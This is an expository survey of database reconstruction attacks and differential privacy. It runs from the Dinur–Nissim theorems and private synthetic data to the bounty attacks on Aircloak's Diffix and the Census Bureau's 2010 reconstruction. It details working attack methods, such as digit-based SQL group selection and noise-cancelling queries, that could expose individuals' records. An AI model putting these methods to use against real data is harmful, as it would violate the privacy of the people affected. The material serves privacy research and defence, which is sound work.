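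Threshold queries count the ill patients below a given age, for every possible age. If all 10,000 patients have different ages, exact answers reveal every patient's bit by subtraction. But very small errors can defeat this attack. If the bits are coin flips, pairing the patients in order of age and swapping the two bits in each pair produces a candidate database that is wrong about roughly 5,000 patients. Yet its counts differ from the true ones by at most 1, because a swap can change a count only when the age limit falls between the two members of a pair. Answers halfway between the two databases' counts are off by at most one half and fit both equally well. As *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes, histograms and threshold queries can have differentially private answers with errors far below √n.

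### Answers that are rarely right

A system that answers fewer than half of its queries accurately can prevent full reconstruction, but it may still violate differential privacy. Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* while studying how two organisations can measure the correlation between their private databases. In their setting, each secret and each query weight is either +1 or −1.

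Suppose a system with data on 100 million people answers 3% of all such queries to within 1 and gives arbitrary answers to the rest. For at least 90% of the people, an attacker who knows everybody else's secret can then work out that person's secret with high probability. The system therefore can't be differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. In general, the attack works if the share of answers within ℓ of the truth is at least 300ℓ/√n, where n is the number of people.

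That is close to the weakest accuracy for which such a theorem could hold. A system that ignores the data and always answers 0 is within ℓ of the true answer on a share of queries also proportional to ℓ/√n. In the example, it would be within 1 about 0.008% of the time. So the share of queries a private system answers this accurately can exceed a useless system's by at most a constant factor, though that factor is nearly 400 here. The attack is impractical at this size because it takes about n³, or 10²⁴, queries.

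When an attack requires knowing everyone else's secret, it raises the question of what counts as reconstruction. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Data Reconstruction* that no single definition may cover every case. They look for one condition that guarantees protection and another that clearly shows there is none.

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) shows that a weak attack can sometimes be turned into a strong one. The weak attack is membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the data used to train a model. Any test that is sufficiently accurate on data from a specially constructed distribution can be turned into a method for recovering the training records themselves.

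The table compares the main attacks on statistical databases. "Small" means well below √n, and ±1 weights are weights of +1 or −1.

| Attack | Error tolerated | Number of queries | Running time | Type of query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinur and Nissim, exhaustive | All errors a vanishing share of n | 2ⁿ | Exponential | Every possible group |
| Dinur and Nissim, linear program | All errors small | n(log n)² | About n⁵(log n)⁴ at worst | Random groups |
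| Dwork and colleagues, linear program | Up to 23.9% of answers wild, the rest small | Proportional to n | About n⁵ at worst | Random bell-curve or ±1 weights |
| Dwork and colleagues, exhaustive | Just under half wild, the rest small | Proportional to n | Exponential | Random ±1 weights |
| Dwork and Yekhanin, Fourier | All errors small | n | n log n | Fixed list of groups |
| Dwork and Yekhanin, one bit at a time | Just under half wild, the rest far below the largest weight | p − 1 per bit | About p⁴ per bit | Weights from 0 to p − 1 |
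| Kasiviswanathan and colleagues | All errors below √n and √(Aʳ), less logarithmic factors | About Aʳ | Polynomial | Cross-tabulations with random known attributes |
| Haitner and colleagues, all other bits known | All wild except a share of 300ℓ/√n within ℓ | About n³ | Polynomial | ±1 weights |

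## How accurately many queries can be answered with differential privacy

Every reconstruction attack also sets a minimum error for differentially private systems. At ε = 1, an attacker can correctly guess a bit chosen by a fair coin flip at most 73% of the time. Suppose a private method answered a set of queries to within E in nine runs out of ten, and an attack could recover 90% of the bits from any answers that accurate. The attacker would then get at least 81% of the bits right on average, which exceeds the 73% limit, so no such method can exist. Ullman states the same rule for ε and δ both equal to 0.1.

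On a database of 10,000 patients, Dwork and Yekhanin's Fourier attack uses 16,384 queries and gets at most 36E² of the patients' secret bits wrong, where E is the largest error in any answer. A differentially private method with ε = 1 must leave the attacker wrong about at least 2,689 patients on average, so it can't guarantee an error below 8.6 on those queries.

### Adding noise to every answer

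The simplest method for many queries, the *Gaussian mechanism*, adds independent bell-curve noise to each answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ people and the system answers k counting queries, Dwork and colleagues measure the privacy loss by

ρ = k / (2σ²).

The system is then (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)).

For 10,000 queries about 10,000 patients, with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 535. An exact calculation lowers σ to about 420, still well above the square-root threshold of 100. With σ at 535, a researcher could distinguish a true count of 3,000 ill patients from one of 5,000, but not reliably from one of 3,500. The largest of the 10,000 errors would probably be around 2,100.

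When k = n, this noise and the minimum error needed to prevent reconstruction both grow like √n, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants are known much less precisely, with a proven minimum of about 9 and a working method that needs several hundred.

Under basic composition, Laplace noise for the same 10,000 queries would have a standard deviation of about 14,000, more than the number of patients. Gaussian noise can be much smaller because it grows in proportion to √k instead of k. As in Dinur and Nissim's 2003 proof, the answers shift the attacker's odds in both directions, and the shifts mostly cancel out. With σ = 535, the logarithm of the odds typically moves by only about 0.19 over all 10,000 answers, compared with about 19 if every answer shifted it the same way. δ allows for the very rare cases in which it moves by more than 1.

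*Advanced composition*, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, extends this argument to any differentially private releases. If each of k releases is ε₀-differentially private and ε₀ is small, the total ε is at most about

ε₀√(2k log(1/δ)) + kε₀².

For 10,000 releases at ε₀ = 0.001 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 10, while advanced composition gives 0.54 with δ set to one in a million. This lower total requires δ to be above zero.

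The number of queries that the Gaussian mechanism can answer with a given percentage accuracy grows like the square of the database's size. If noise of 1% of the database's size is acceptable, a hospital with 10,000 patients can answer about 350 queries, and one with a million patients can answer about 3.5 million.

### Choosing a synthetic database

Independent noise is useless for much larger sets of queries. Suppose each record has 30 yes-or-no attributes, and researchers want every count like "women over 60 who smoke". Each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, so there are 3³⁰ counts, or about 206 trillion. The Gaussian mechanism would need noise with a standard deviation of about 77 million people, which would make the answers meaningless even for a database of 12 million patients.

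*A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* (Blum, Ligett and Roth, 2008) described a method that can answer all of these queries with an error of at most 10% of the database's size. The method releases *synthetic data*, a database of invented records in the same format as the real ones, and researchers compute their own counts from it.

The method works because a small database can closely match a large one on many queries. A random sample of log k/α² real records almost certainly gives all k percentages to within α, however large the original database is. For 206 trillion queries and an α of five percentage points, that is 13,183 records. The hospital can't safely publish this sample, but it shows that an accurate enough database of that size exists.

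The hospital then takes three steps:

1. List every possible database of 13,183 records. There are about 10^(119,000) of them.
2. For each candidate, find w, the largest error in any of the counts, in people, after scaling the candidate up to 12 million.
3. Pick one candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(−εw/2).

This selection rule is the *exponential mechanism*, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. Changing one real record changes w by at most 1, so it changes each candidate's weight, and therefore the sum of all the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). A candidate's probability is its weight divided by this sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

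The choice is also very likely to be accurate. At ε = 1, a candidate with an error above 1.2 million people is about 10^(130,000) times less likely than one with an error of 600,000 or less. There are only 10^(119,000) candidates, so the chance of choosing any candidate with an error above 1.2 million is negligible.

If N is the number of different records that could exist, here 2³⁰, the error in people is at most about

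n^(2/3) × (log N × log k / ε)^(1/3),

times a constant. Squaring the number of queries only doubles log k, which raises the error by about 26%. With the Gaussian mechanism, going from a million queries to a trillion multiplies the noise by 1,000.

The formula is consistent with the attack that uses every possible query. If k is 2ⁿ, log k is proportional to n, and the permitted error is at least proportional to the size of the database. Blum and colleagues adapted that attack to prove a limit for smaller sets of queries. Suppose the queries can single out every subset of some list of records. On databases with at most half as many people as the list has records, any ε-differentially private method must have an error of at least 1/(2(e^ε + 1)) of the database's size, or about 13% at ε = 1.

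No computer could list 10^(119,000) candidates, so the 2008 result mainly showed that privacy itself doesn't rule out accurate answers to vast numbers of queries.

### Private multiplicative weights

Hardt and Rothblum (2010), in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, reduced both the error and the computation. Their system keeps a public guess at the share of patients who have each of the N possible records. At first, all the shares are equal. When a query arrives, the system does the following:

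1. It computes the true answer and adds Laplace noise, but doesn't release the result yet.
2. It computes the answer that the public guess gives.
3. If the two answers are close, it releases the answer from the guess.
4. If they are far apart, it releases the noisy answer and corrects the guess.

Suppose the records show only whether a patient smokes and has heart disease, so there are four possible records and each starts at 25%. The first query asks what share of patients smoke. The guess gives 50%, but the noisy answer is 41%. The system multiplies the shares of both kinds of smoker by 0.8, then rescales all four shares so that they add up to 100%. The guess now gives 44.4% for smokers. It also gives 22.2% instead of 25% for smokers with heart disease, which nobody has asked about yet. (The paper's pseudocode makes the correction in the wrong direction, but its explanation is right.)

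The number of corrections is limited no matter how many queries arrive. Hardt and Rothblum measure the gap between the guess and the real data with *relative entropy*, which starts at no more than log N and can't fall below zero. Each correction almost certainly reduces the relative entropy by at least √(log N)/n, so the system makes at most n√(log N) corrections.

The other answers add almost nothing to the privacy loss. Anyone can work out the guess from the answers already released, so an answer taken from it reveals only that the noisy answer was close enough to the guess. If the noisy answer was well within the limit, changing one patient's record would not have altered this. Only borderline cases add to the privacy loss, and at least a sixth of them lead to a correction. Since the number of corrections is limited, the number of borderline cases is too.

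The error in people is at most about

√n × (log N)^(1/4) × log k × log(1/δ) / ε,

times a constant. Later analyses replaced log k with its square root. For 12 million patients, √n is about 3,500, whereas n^(2/3) in the 2008 formula is about 52,000. However, the constants in the 2010 proof are large. With its settings, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the hospital with 30 attributes would correct the guess only if it was wrong by more than 12 times the number of patients. The proof establishes how the error grows, but its guarantee is meaningless at this size.

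Each query takes time roughly proportional to N. With 30 attributes, N is about a billion, which is manageable. With 100 attributes, it is about 10³⁰. Ullman (2017), in *Private Multiplicative Weights*, calls the method's efficiency optimal in the worst case, "although still exponential time". Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general method that produces synthetic data can be much faster. Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved this holds even if the synthetic data only have to be accurate about pairs of attributes. A system can easily publish noisy counts for all the pairs in an ordinary table, but it is hard to find invented records that match all those counts at once.

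### Methods in practical use

Despite the worst-case limits, some methods can work well on typical data. Hardt, Ligett and McSherry, in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release* (2012), combined the two approaches. Their method, MWEM, uses the exponential mechanism to find a query that the current guess answers badly, measures the true answer with noise and corrects the guess. It repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds. In their experiments, MWEM was more accurate on real data than earlier methods.

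AIM, a leading method in 2025 and 2026, uses a similar loop. According to *SoK* (2026), AIM repeatedly selects the small cross-tabulation that would most improve its model, measures it with noise and refits the model. The model is a *graphical model*, which builds the full distribution from small overlapping tables, so AIM doesn't have to store a share for each of the N possible records. AIM then generates synthetic records from the model.

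According to *Differentially Private Paired Table-Image Multimodal Synthesis* (2026), existing benchmarks show that AIM is the strongest method in most common situations. Its closest rival is PrivMRF, which also fits a graphical model to small tables. The two often tie in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025), where PrivMRF does better on some measures, and their results are also close in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026). *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that methods based on small tables consistently beat deep neural networks on tabular data.

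Data holders have used such methods for real releases. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes using AIM to prepare behavioural health data for publication. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) notes that Israel's National Live Birth Registry used an older method, PrivBayes.

### A limit from fingerprinting codes

When records have only a few attributes, reconstruction attacks explain most of the error in the best private methods. Hereditary discrepancy, the highest discrepancy on any subset of the patients, gives a more specific limit on accuracy for a particular set of queries. Aleksandar Nikolov, Kunal Talwar and Li Zhang found a private method that works for any set of queries. Its error exceeds the best possible error for that set by at most a factor that grows with the number of attributes and the logarithm of the number of queries.

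These limits are weak when records have many attributes. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of patients who have each of A attributes, to within one third. Without privacy, a sample of around log A people is enough. The best private methods need around √A people, and until 2013 nobody had proved that a private method needs more than about log A.

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that about √A people are necessary. They used *fingerprinting codes*, a tool against film piracy. A distributor hides a different list of bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy of a film. Several pirates may combine their copies to disguise the source, but where all their codewords have the same bit, the combined copy has it too. The codewords are chosen so that the distributor can identify at least one of the pirates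 from the combined copy. Gábor Tardos built codes that work against n pirates with codewords of length about n², up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose each patient's attributes form a codeword. If all patients have an attribute, its true share is 1, and an answer within one third of that rounds to 1. If none has it, the answer rounds to 0. The rounded answers are therefore a valid pirate copy, and the distributor's method identifies someone in the database. Differential privacy rules out such identification, because the same answers would be almost as likely if that person's record were replaced. So no differentially private system can answer roughly n² such questions about n people, even with errors as large as one third.

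By combining this argument with reconstruction, Bun and colleagues also proved a more general limit. For some large sets of k queries, a private method with error α, as a share of the database, needs at least about

√A × log k / (α²ε)

people. Private multiplicative weights needs about the same number, apart from logarithmic factors. An analyst with no privacy requirement needs only about log k/α², so the extra cost of privacy is a factor of about √A.

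### Finding a person in the averages

Fingerprinting codes use artificial records, but attackers can also use averages of real data to tell whether a person's record was included. This attack, called *membership inference*, can succeed where reconstruction is impossible.

Suppose a study of 1,000 people publishes how common each of 100,000 genetic variants is among its participants. For simplicity, assume that half the wider population has each variant, and that the variants are independent. An attacker has Mr X's DNA and wants to know whether he took part. For each variant Mr X has, the attacker adds the amount by which the share of participants with that variant exceeds one half. For each variant Mr X lacks, the attacker subtracts that amount.

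If Mr X wasn't in the study, the positive and negative amounts mostly cancel, and the total is around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If he was, his DNA moved each share by 1/2,000 in his direction. That is far too little to notice in any one figure, but over 100,000 variants it adds up to 50, which is ten standard deviations above zero.

Noise makes the test less reliable but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the study adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 people to every count, which is more than √n (about 32 here), the total for a participant is still about three standard deviations above zero. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 75% of participants. The attacker needs no DNA from anyone else in the study, whereas a reconstruction attack would require knowing the other participants' attributes.

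Nils Homer and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on real genetic data in 2008. They used the published frequencies of genetic variants in a study, the frequencies in the general population and the DNA of the person they were looking for. If everyone in the study group has a particular disease, learning that somebody took part reveals that they have it. As Dwork and colleagues recount, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by changing the rules for access to such statistics. Real genomes are harder to attack than the example, because neighbouring variants tend to occur together and so provide less independent evidence.

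Later proofs hold however the system chooses its errors. If the averages are exact, an attacker needs a number of attributes roughly proportional to n. If the errors are as large as a fixed share of the database, the attacker needs about n² attributes but only one other person's data for comparison. The proofs guarantee only about as many identifications as publishing an equally accurate random sample would allow, because the system might have computed its averages from such a small sample. If the answers depend only on the true averages, the system treats all participants alike, and the attacker can identify nearly every one of them.

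A data holder who checks only for reconstruction could therefore approve statistics that reveal who took part in a study. Differential privacy limits both reconstruction and membership inference. Dwork and colleagues argue that its broader protection requires no extra noise in this setting, because the Gaussian mechanism adds only about as much as is needed to stop those two attacks. Their claim concerns how the noise grows and ignores constant factors.

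### The "fundamental law"

Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook on differential privacy sums up these limits as the "fundamental law of information recovery". *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* states the law as "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." The law informally summarizes several theorems, each with its own queries and error level. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

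| Queries | Errors that allow an attack | What the attacker learns | Error of known private methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2ⁿ groups | Up to a few percent of n | Most secret bits | Proportional to n |
| About n random groups | Below about √n | Most secret bits | About √n |
| k random groups, with k far above n | Below about √(n log(k/n)) | Most secret bits | About √(n log k) × (log N)^(1/4) |
| Shares for about n² attributes | A fixed share of n | That a particular person is in the data | A fixed share of n |
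| One histogram | No general attack | Depends on the cells | About 3 at ε = 1, for any number of cells |

The slogan doesn't specify which questions are dangerous. A histogram, for example, needs very little noise even if it has thousands of cells.

How many questions are too many varies from case to case. Reconstructing a whole database of n coin-flip bits takes roughly n queries, but two exact totals were enough to reveal the only female professor's salary. The theorems give the threshold for "overly accurate" answers as a rate of growth, such as √n, so a hospital with 10,000 patients can't use them to tell whether an error of 20 or 200 is safe. What is safe also depends on what the attacker already knows about the patients and whether the attacker wants to recover their secret bits or find out who is in the data.

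The law's converse is false, because inaccurate answers can still destroy privacy, as the example of noise that is always even shows.

Synthetic data are subject to the same limits as any other release. An attacker can count the synthetic records in different groups and treat the counts as query answers. If the counts are accurate enough for enough groups, the linear programming attack works on them too.

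## Reconstruction of data from a commercial query system

A privacy budget eventually forces analysts to stop asking questions. The German start-up Aircloak sold a query system without one, called Diffix, which it developed with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Analysts could ask unlimited questions and got answers with little noise. Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018) argued in *Diffix-Birch* that a budget severely limits the usefulness of differential privacy. They added that Google and Apple, the only operational users they knew of, effectively set no limit on the total privacy loss.

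Under the reconstruction theorems, a system like this can be safe only if analysts can't ask the kinds of questions that the attacks need.

### How Diffix protected its answers

Diffix sat between the analyst and the database. It received queries in SQL, the standard database language, and distorted the answers before returning them. A typical query counted the people who met certain conditions, such as working in computer science and being 20 years old. For each condition, Diffix added two values to the count, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It calculated the first, the static noise, from the text of the condition and a secret key. The second, the dynamic noise, also depended on which people matched the query. Repeating a query therefore gave the same answer.

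Static noise protects against an analyst who splits a group in different ways to find its exact size. To find the size of the computer science department, the analyst could count its 20-year-olds, count everyone else in it and add the two answers. Doing the same with age 21, then 22 and so on gives many estimates of the same total. If the noise depended only on the query as a whole, averaging these estimates would remove it. But the static noise for "computer science" is the same in every query, so averaging does not remove it.

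Dynamic noise protects people who stand out. Suppose the department has only one woman, and the analyst asks how many people earn each salary, first among the men and then in the whole department. With static noise alone, the two answers would differ by the same amount for every salary except hers. Dynamic noise makes the difference vary from one salary to the next.

Diffix also hid small counts. It never reported a group of fewer than two people, and it hid larger groups that fell below a threshold drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Varying the threshold made it harder to infer a group's exact size from a missing answer. Diffix also rejected many kinds of SQL, including the OR operator, which tracker attacks rely on.

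Francis and his colleagues knew about Dinur and Nissim's attack. They assumed that an attacker would need a separate condition to select each member of a random group. Each condition adds noise, so selecting 5,000 of 10,000 patients this way would add at least 5,000 noise values, with a combined standard deviation of at least 71. That is close to the square-root threshold of 100. The attack failed in their own experiments because of this noise.

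### Random groups from arithmetic

Cohen and Nissim attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, in which each client had a unique number. They found a single condition that selected about half of the clients. It multiplied the client number by a small prime, raised the product to a fractional power and checked one decimal digit of the result.

For example, client 2744 gives (2 × 2744)^0.7, or 414.562…, and client 2745 gives 414.668…. If the group consists of clients whose numbers have a third decimal below 5, it includes client 2744 but not client 2745. As *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains, SQL can express this test with ordinary rounding. The query multiplies the number by 100, then rounds down both the product and the product plus one half. The two results are equal exactly when the third decimal is below 5.

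Changing the prime, the power or the digit gives a new group. Cohen and Nissim used 25 primes, 14 powers, five digit positions and two versions of the test, for 3,500 queries in all. The groups weren't truly random, but they were varied enough for the attack, and anyone who knew the client numbers could work out who was in each one.

The first test covered clients numbered 2000 to 3000, who had 73 loans. The attackers wanted to know which loans had status C, one of four possible grades. The noise in each answer had a standard deviation of 4, less than half of √73. The noise would have been about the same for a million clients, because the queries would have needed no more conditions.

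Some of the noise was the same in every answer because every query specified the same range of client numbers and the same loan status. Averaging can't remove this shared error, but the error has little effect on the attack. An error of 2, spread over groups of about 36 people, changes each person's estimated value by about 0.05, which is rarely enough to affect the rounding.

Cohen and Nissim solved the 2007 version of the linear program, which minimises the total distance between a candidate's counts and the answers. They tested four ranges of client numbers, using 3,500 queries for each. They carried out the attack during a competition, where they also required each error to be at most 20, five times its standard deviation. They removed this limit when they reanalysed the same answers.

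| Client numbers | Loans | Target status | Accuracy with the limit | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–3000 | 73 | C | 100% | 100% |
| 3000–5000 | 110 | C | 100% | 100% |
| 5000–7000 | 130 | C | 95.4% | 100% |
| 10000–12000 | 142 | A | 75.4% | 100% |

The poor result in the last range puzzled them, especially as more queries made it worse. They traced it to Diffix's arithmetic. Some powers of these larger client numbers have 12 digits before the decimal point, and Diffix didn't calculate enough decimals, so some of its groups contained the wrong people. Dropping the highest powers left 2,000 queries and restored perfect accuracy. Removing the limit also worked, probably because the 2007 program by itself tolerates some answers with very large errors.

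### Why more noise would not have been enough

The researchers then simulated the attack to see how its accuracy depends on the noise, the number of queries and the number of people. With 100 people and noise of 4, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 99% when the noise reached 5, and below 95% when it reached 7. The size of the database made little difference.

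Statistical theory explains this pattern. When there are many more queries than people, the typical error in each estimated bit is roughly proportional to the noise divided by the square root of the number of queries. If the noise doubles, the attacker therefore needs about four times as many queries to reach the same accuracy. By this rule, noise of 10, equal to √n for 100 people, would raise the number of queries needed for 95% accuracy from 1,150 to about 7,200.

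The square-root threshold is less protective here than in the 2003 theorem because independent noise averages out over enough queries and, unlike deliberately chosen errors, can't keep every answer halfway between those of two databases. If all the noise in Diffix's 3,500 answers had been independent, ε would be about 187 under the formula for the Gaussian mechanism with δ at one in a million, which is practically no privacy guarantee.

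### What the attacker had to know

The attack on the real system required a complete list of the client numbers in the chosen range. A former employee might have one, but a stranger probably wouldn't.

Cohen and Nissim therefore simulated an attack to find the client numbers. They took a range of 100 possible numbers, treated whether each client existed as the secret bit, and left loan status out of the queries. The attack found 11 of the 12 real clients and no false ones. An attacker could then use this list to try to learn their loan status. However, this was one test on a favourable range, which they had chosen using exact counts because it contained unusually many clients. They thought an attacker could find such a range by querying Diffix.

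### The company's response

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of $100 to $5,000 for extracting personal data through Diffix, and gave participants full copies of five datasets so they could check their results. Francis (2018), in *Procedures and Rules for Phase 1 of the Diffix Bounty Program*, wrote that mathematical proof would be better in an ideal world, but that 15 years of trying had produced no generally usable method. He also acknowledged that a lack of successful attacks wouldn't prove Diffix secure. Aircloak confirmed that Cohen and Nissim's attack had achieved the best possible score, and according to OpenDP's course slides, the pair received the $5,000 prize.

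They also had a legal reason for attacking a real product. Under European data protection law, only means of identification "reasonably likely to be used" count, so a company could dismiss a theorem as purely theoretical. Aircloak was telling customers that the French data protection authority had found that its product met the legal standard for anonymity.

Aircloak responded by restricting the queries further. The next version, described in MPI-SWS's *Specification for Diffix Cedar*, labelled a column "isolating" if at least 80% of its values each belonged to only one person. Analysts could no longer do arithmetic on such columns, including the column of client numbers.

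Cedar also had to deal with the attack in *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018), which had shown that the noise itself could reveal private attributes. Suppose an attacker asks two versions of a question about a property, one of which excludes Mr X, and adds to both some conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age is not 1,000". If Mr X lacks the property, both versions match the same people, so the dynamic noise from the extra conditions cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If he has it, the noise differs, and each extra condition tends to widen the gap between the answers. Cedar blocked this by rejecting "is not" conditions unless the excluded value was common in the database.

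In a second bounty programme in 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban on arithmetic on isolating columns. Their dataset of New York taxi rides recorded the latitude of each pickup to six decimal places. Many rides had a latitude of zero and few had a unique one, so Diffix didn't label the column isolating. But the attackers selected three trip distances that gave them about 450 rides, all with different latitudes. They then applied the same digit trick to the latitudes and worked out with over 95% accuracy whether each passenger had paid by cash or card.

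The team extended the method to longer secrets by asking for sums of one digit at a time, and recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in a test column perfectly. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. Francis (2021), in *Specification of Diffix Dogwood*, lists this rule among the defences of the version after Cedar. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* warns that such a cycle of attacks and repairs may never end, but also praises Aircloak for opening its product to scrutiny.

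### What became of Diffix

Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues admit in *Diffix Elm* (2022) that the product "ultimately failed to achieve widespread use", even though it was free for universities and charities. They attribute this to Diffix being too hard to install, evaluate and use, partly because of its many restrictions, and don't directly blame the attacks. Development moved to Open Diffix, an open-source project that the Max Planck Institute supported. *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems* (2025) still includes Diffix in a comparison of such tools.

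Elm, the version that Open Diffix is based on, is far simpler. Analysts can only count people grouped by the values in chosen columns, and they can't filter the data or do general arithmetic. Elm has one mode for analysts who might attempt an attack and a less restricted one for analysts the data holder trusts.

The makers tested both modes against a new reconstruction attack that formed groups from parts of long random identifiers. In the stricter mode, an attacker who already knew half the secret bits closed at most 20% of the gap between the accuracy of a statistical guess and perfect accuracy. For a bit that half the people have, the attacker would be right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In the trusted mode, some attacks were very effective. The makers said that nobody would run one by accident and that the queries would leave a distinctive pattern in the logs.

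### Whether the theorem's queries are realistic

The history of Diffix is strong evidence that a few simple restrictions don't prevent the attack from the 2003 theorem on systems that accept a wide range of queries. A common objection to the theorem is that such restrictions would be enough, because real users don't ask about random groups of people. Diffix's designers knew about the attack and tried to block it, but outsiders twice built suitable groups from ordinary mathematical functions. These were tests on data that the attackers could check, so they don't show how often criminals would attempt such an attack, but they do show that an attacker with the right identifiers could carry it out on a laptop.

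Elm's stricter mode suggests that a very narrow query language can stop the known versions of the attack. But analysts can no longer do most of what they could with earlier versions of the system, and its makers concede that they can only test attacks they know about.

The case is much weaker evidence about fixed tables, such as those in a census, because the agency chooses every query. The makers of Elm also tried reconstructing small artificial datasets from noisy tables of every combination of three to five columns. On average, this attack closed less than half of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, but they hadn't tried hard to find a better attack.

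## What the US Census Bureau's reconstruction of the 2010 census showed

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, and users could not choose which ones. In 2018, Bureau researchers tested whether an outsider could rebuild people's census records from those statistics. They largely succeeded, and the Bureau used the result to justify adopting differential privacy for the 2020 census. Critics replied that the reconstruction did little better than guessing.

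### Turning tables into people

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) explains database reconstruction using an invented block of seven residents. In the example, a statistical agency publishes figures about the block but withholds any based on only one or two people.

| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
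| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The row for males by itself fits 30 different sets of ages, if everyone is at least one year old. Only one set of residents fits all the rows, and an attacker can find it by hand. Multiplying each group's mean age by its count gives the sum of the ages in that group.

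1. The ages of the four Black residents add up to 194, and those of the three Black females to 110. So the fourth Black resident is a male aged 84.
2. The three males' ages add up to 132, with a median of 30. One is 84, so the others are 30 and 18. Both are white, because the block has only one Black male.
3. The three white residents' ages add up to 72. Two of them are 30 and 18, so the third is 24, and she is female because the block has no more males.
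4. One Black female is 36, the median, so the other two have ages that add up to 74. The median for all four Black residents is 51, halfway between 36 and the next age up, which must be 66. The youngest is therefore 8.
5. The four married adults' ages add up to 216, and those of all six adults to 258. The two single adults' ages add up to 42, so they are the residents aged 18 and 24.

The agency withheld the figures for Black males because there was only one, but the first step still finds him. If the agency had also withheld the rows for males and females, there would be eight possible solutions, differing only in the sexes of the three white residents. The attacker would still know everyone's age, race and marital status, and the sexes of the four Black residents.

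The real census tables for a block contain counts, not means and medians. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each type, where a type is a combination of sex, age band, race and ethnicity. With two sexes, 38 age bands, 63 racial categories and two ethnicities (Hispanic or not), there are 9,576 types. Each published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, which gives an equation. Finding whole numbers that satisfy all the equations is an integer programming problem, which Dinur and Nissim avoided by allowing fractions. Commercial software can solve the census problems because it can handle each small area separately.

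The 2003 theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work, because it assumes random groups, and the Bureau chose its tables for other reasons. The attacker has to check whether the tables determine the records in each block. The attacker's job is easier than in 2003 in one respect, because the Bureau altered the records before counting them instead of adding noise to the counts, so the 2010 tables agreed with one another perfectly.

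### How swapping protected the records

In the 1980 census, the Bureau protected people's privacy by leaving sensitive figures blank. This made it harder to draw voting districts of equal population, which requires figures for every block. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau instead swapped a small share of households with similar households nearby, targeting those that stood out in their area, and computed the tables from the altered file. The 2010 swaps did not change any block's total population or number of adults, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer point out in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023).

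An attacker who solves the equations perfectly therefore recovers the swapped file, not people's original answers. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer consider this adequate protection if the agency has altered the records enough. But the Bureau hadn't altered many records. According to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), the swapped file agreed with the original on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity for 96.4% of records overall and 74.0% in blocks with fewer than ten people.

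The Bureau didn't think swapping made individual records safe to publish, so it released only a 10% sample of them and gave no location more precise than an area with at least 100,000 people. But it published tables from the same swapped file for single blocks, some with only one resident, because it assumed that totals revealed less than records. A successful reconstruction would give outsiders the file that these rules were meant to keep secret.

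### How much the Bureau reconstructed

In the first results, 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched a confidential record on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. If the age could be off by one year, 70.98% matched. *Equitable differential privacy* describes these figures as shares of the population that the Bureau could "re-identify", but the reconstructed records had no names.

In their full account, Abowd and colleagues used 34 sets of tables containing about five billion independent statistics, roughly 3% of what the Bureau had published. They rebuilt a record for each of the 308,745,538 people in the census. The exact match rate hardly changed, at 46.6%, but 91.9% of the records matched when the researchers compared age bands instead of exact ages.

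The gap between 46.6% and 91.9% comes from how the tables report age. Block tables give single years only up to 21, and then mostly five-year bands. Tables for census tracts, which are larger areas made up of many blocks, give single years but don't show which block a person lives in. The solver therefore often has to pick an exact age arbitrarily within the right band.

Two of the tables list how many males and females each block has in every age band, so the solver only has to work out each person's race and ethnicity. In one Alabama block with 16 residents, the tables show three women aged 55 to 59. The table for white residents includes one of them, and the table for Black residents includes the other two. The same kind of comparison gives the race and ethnicity of everyone else in the block.

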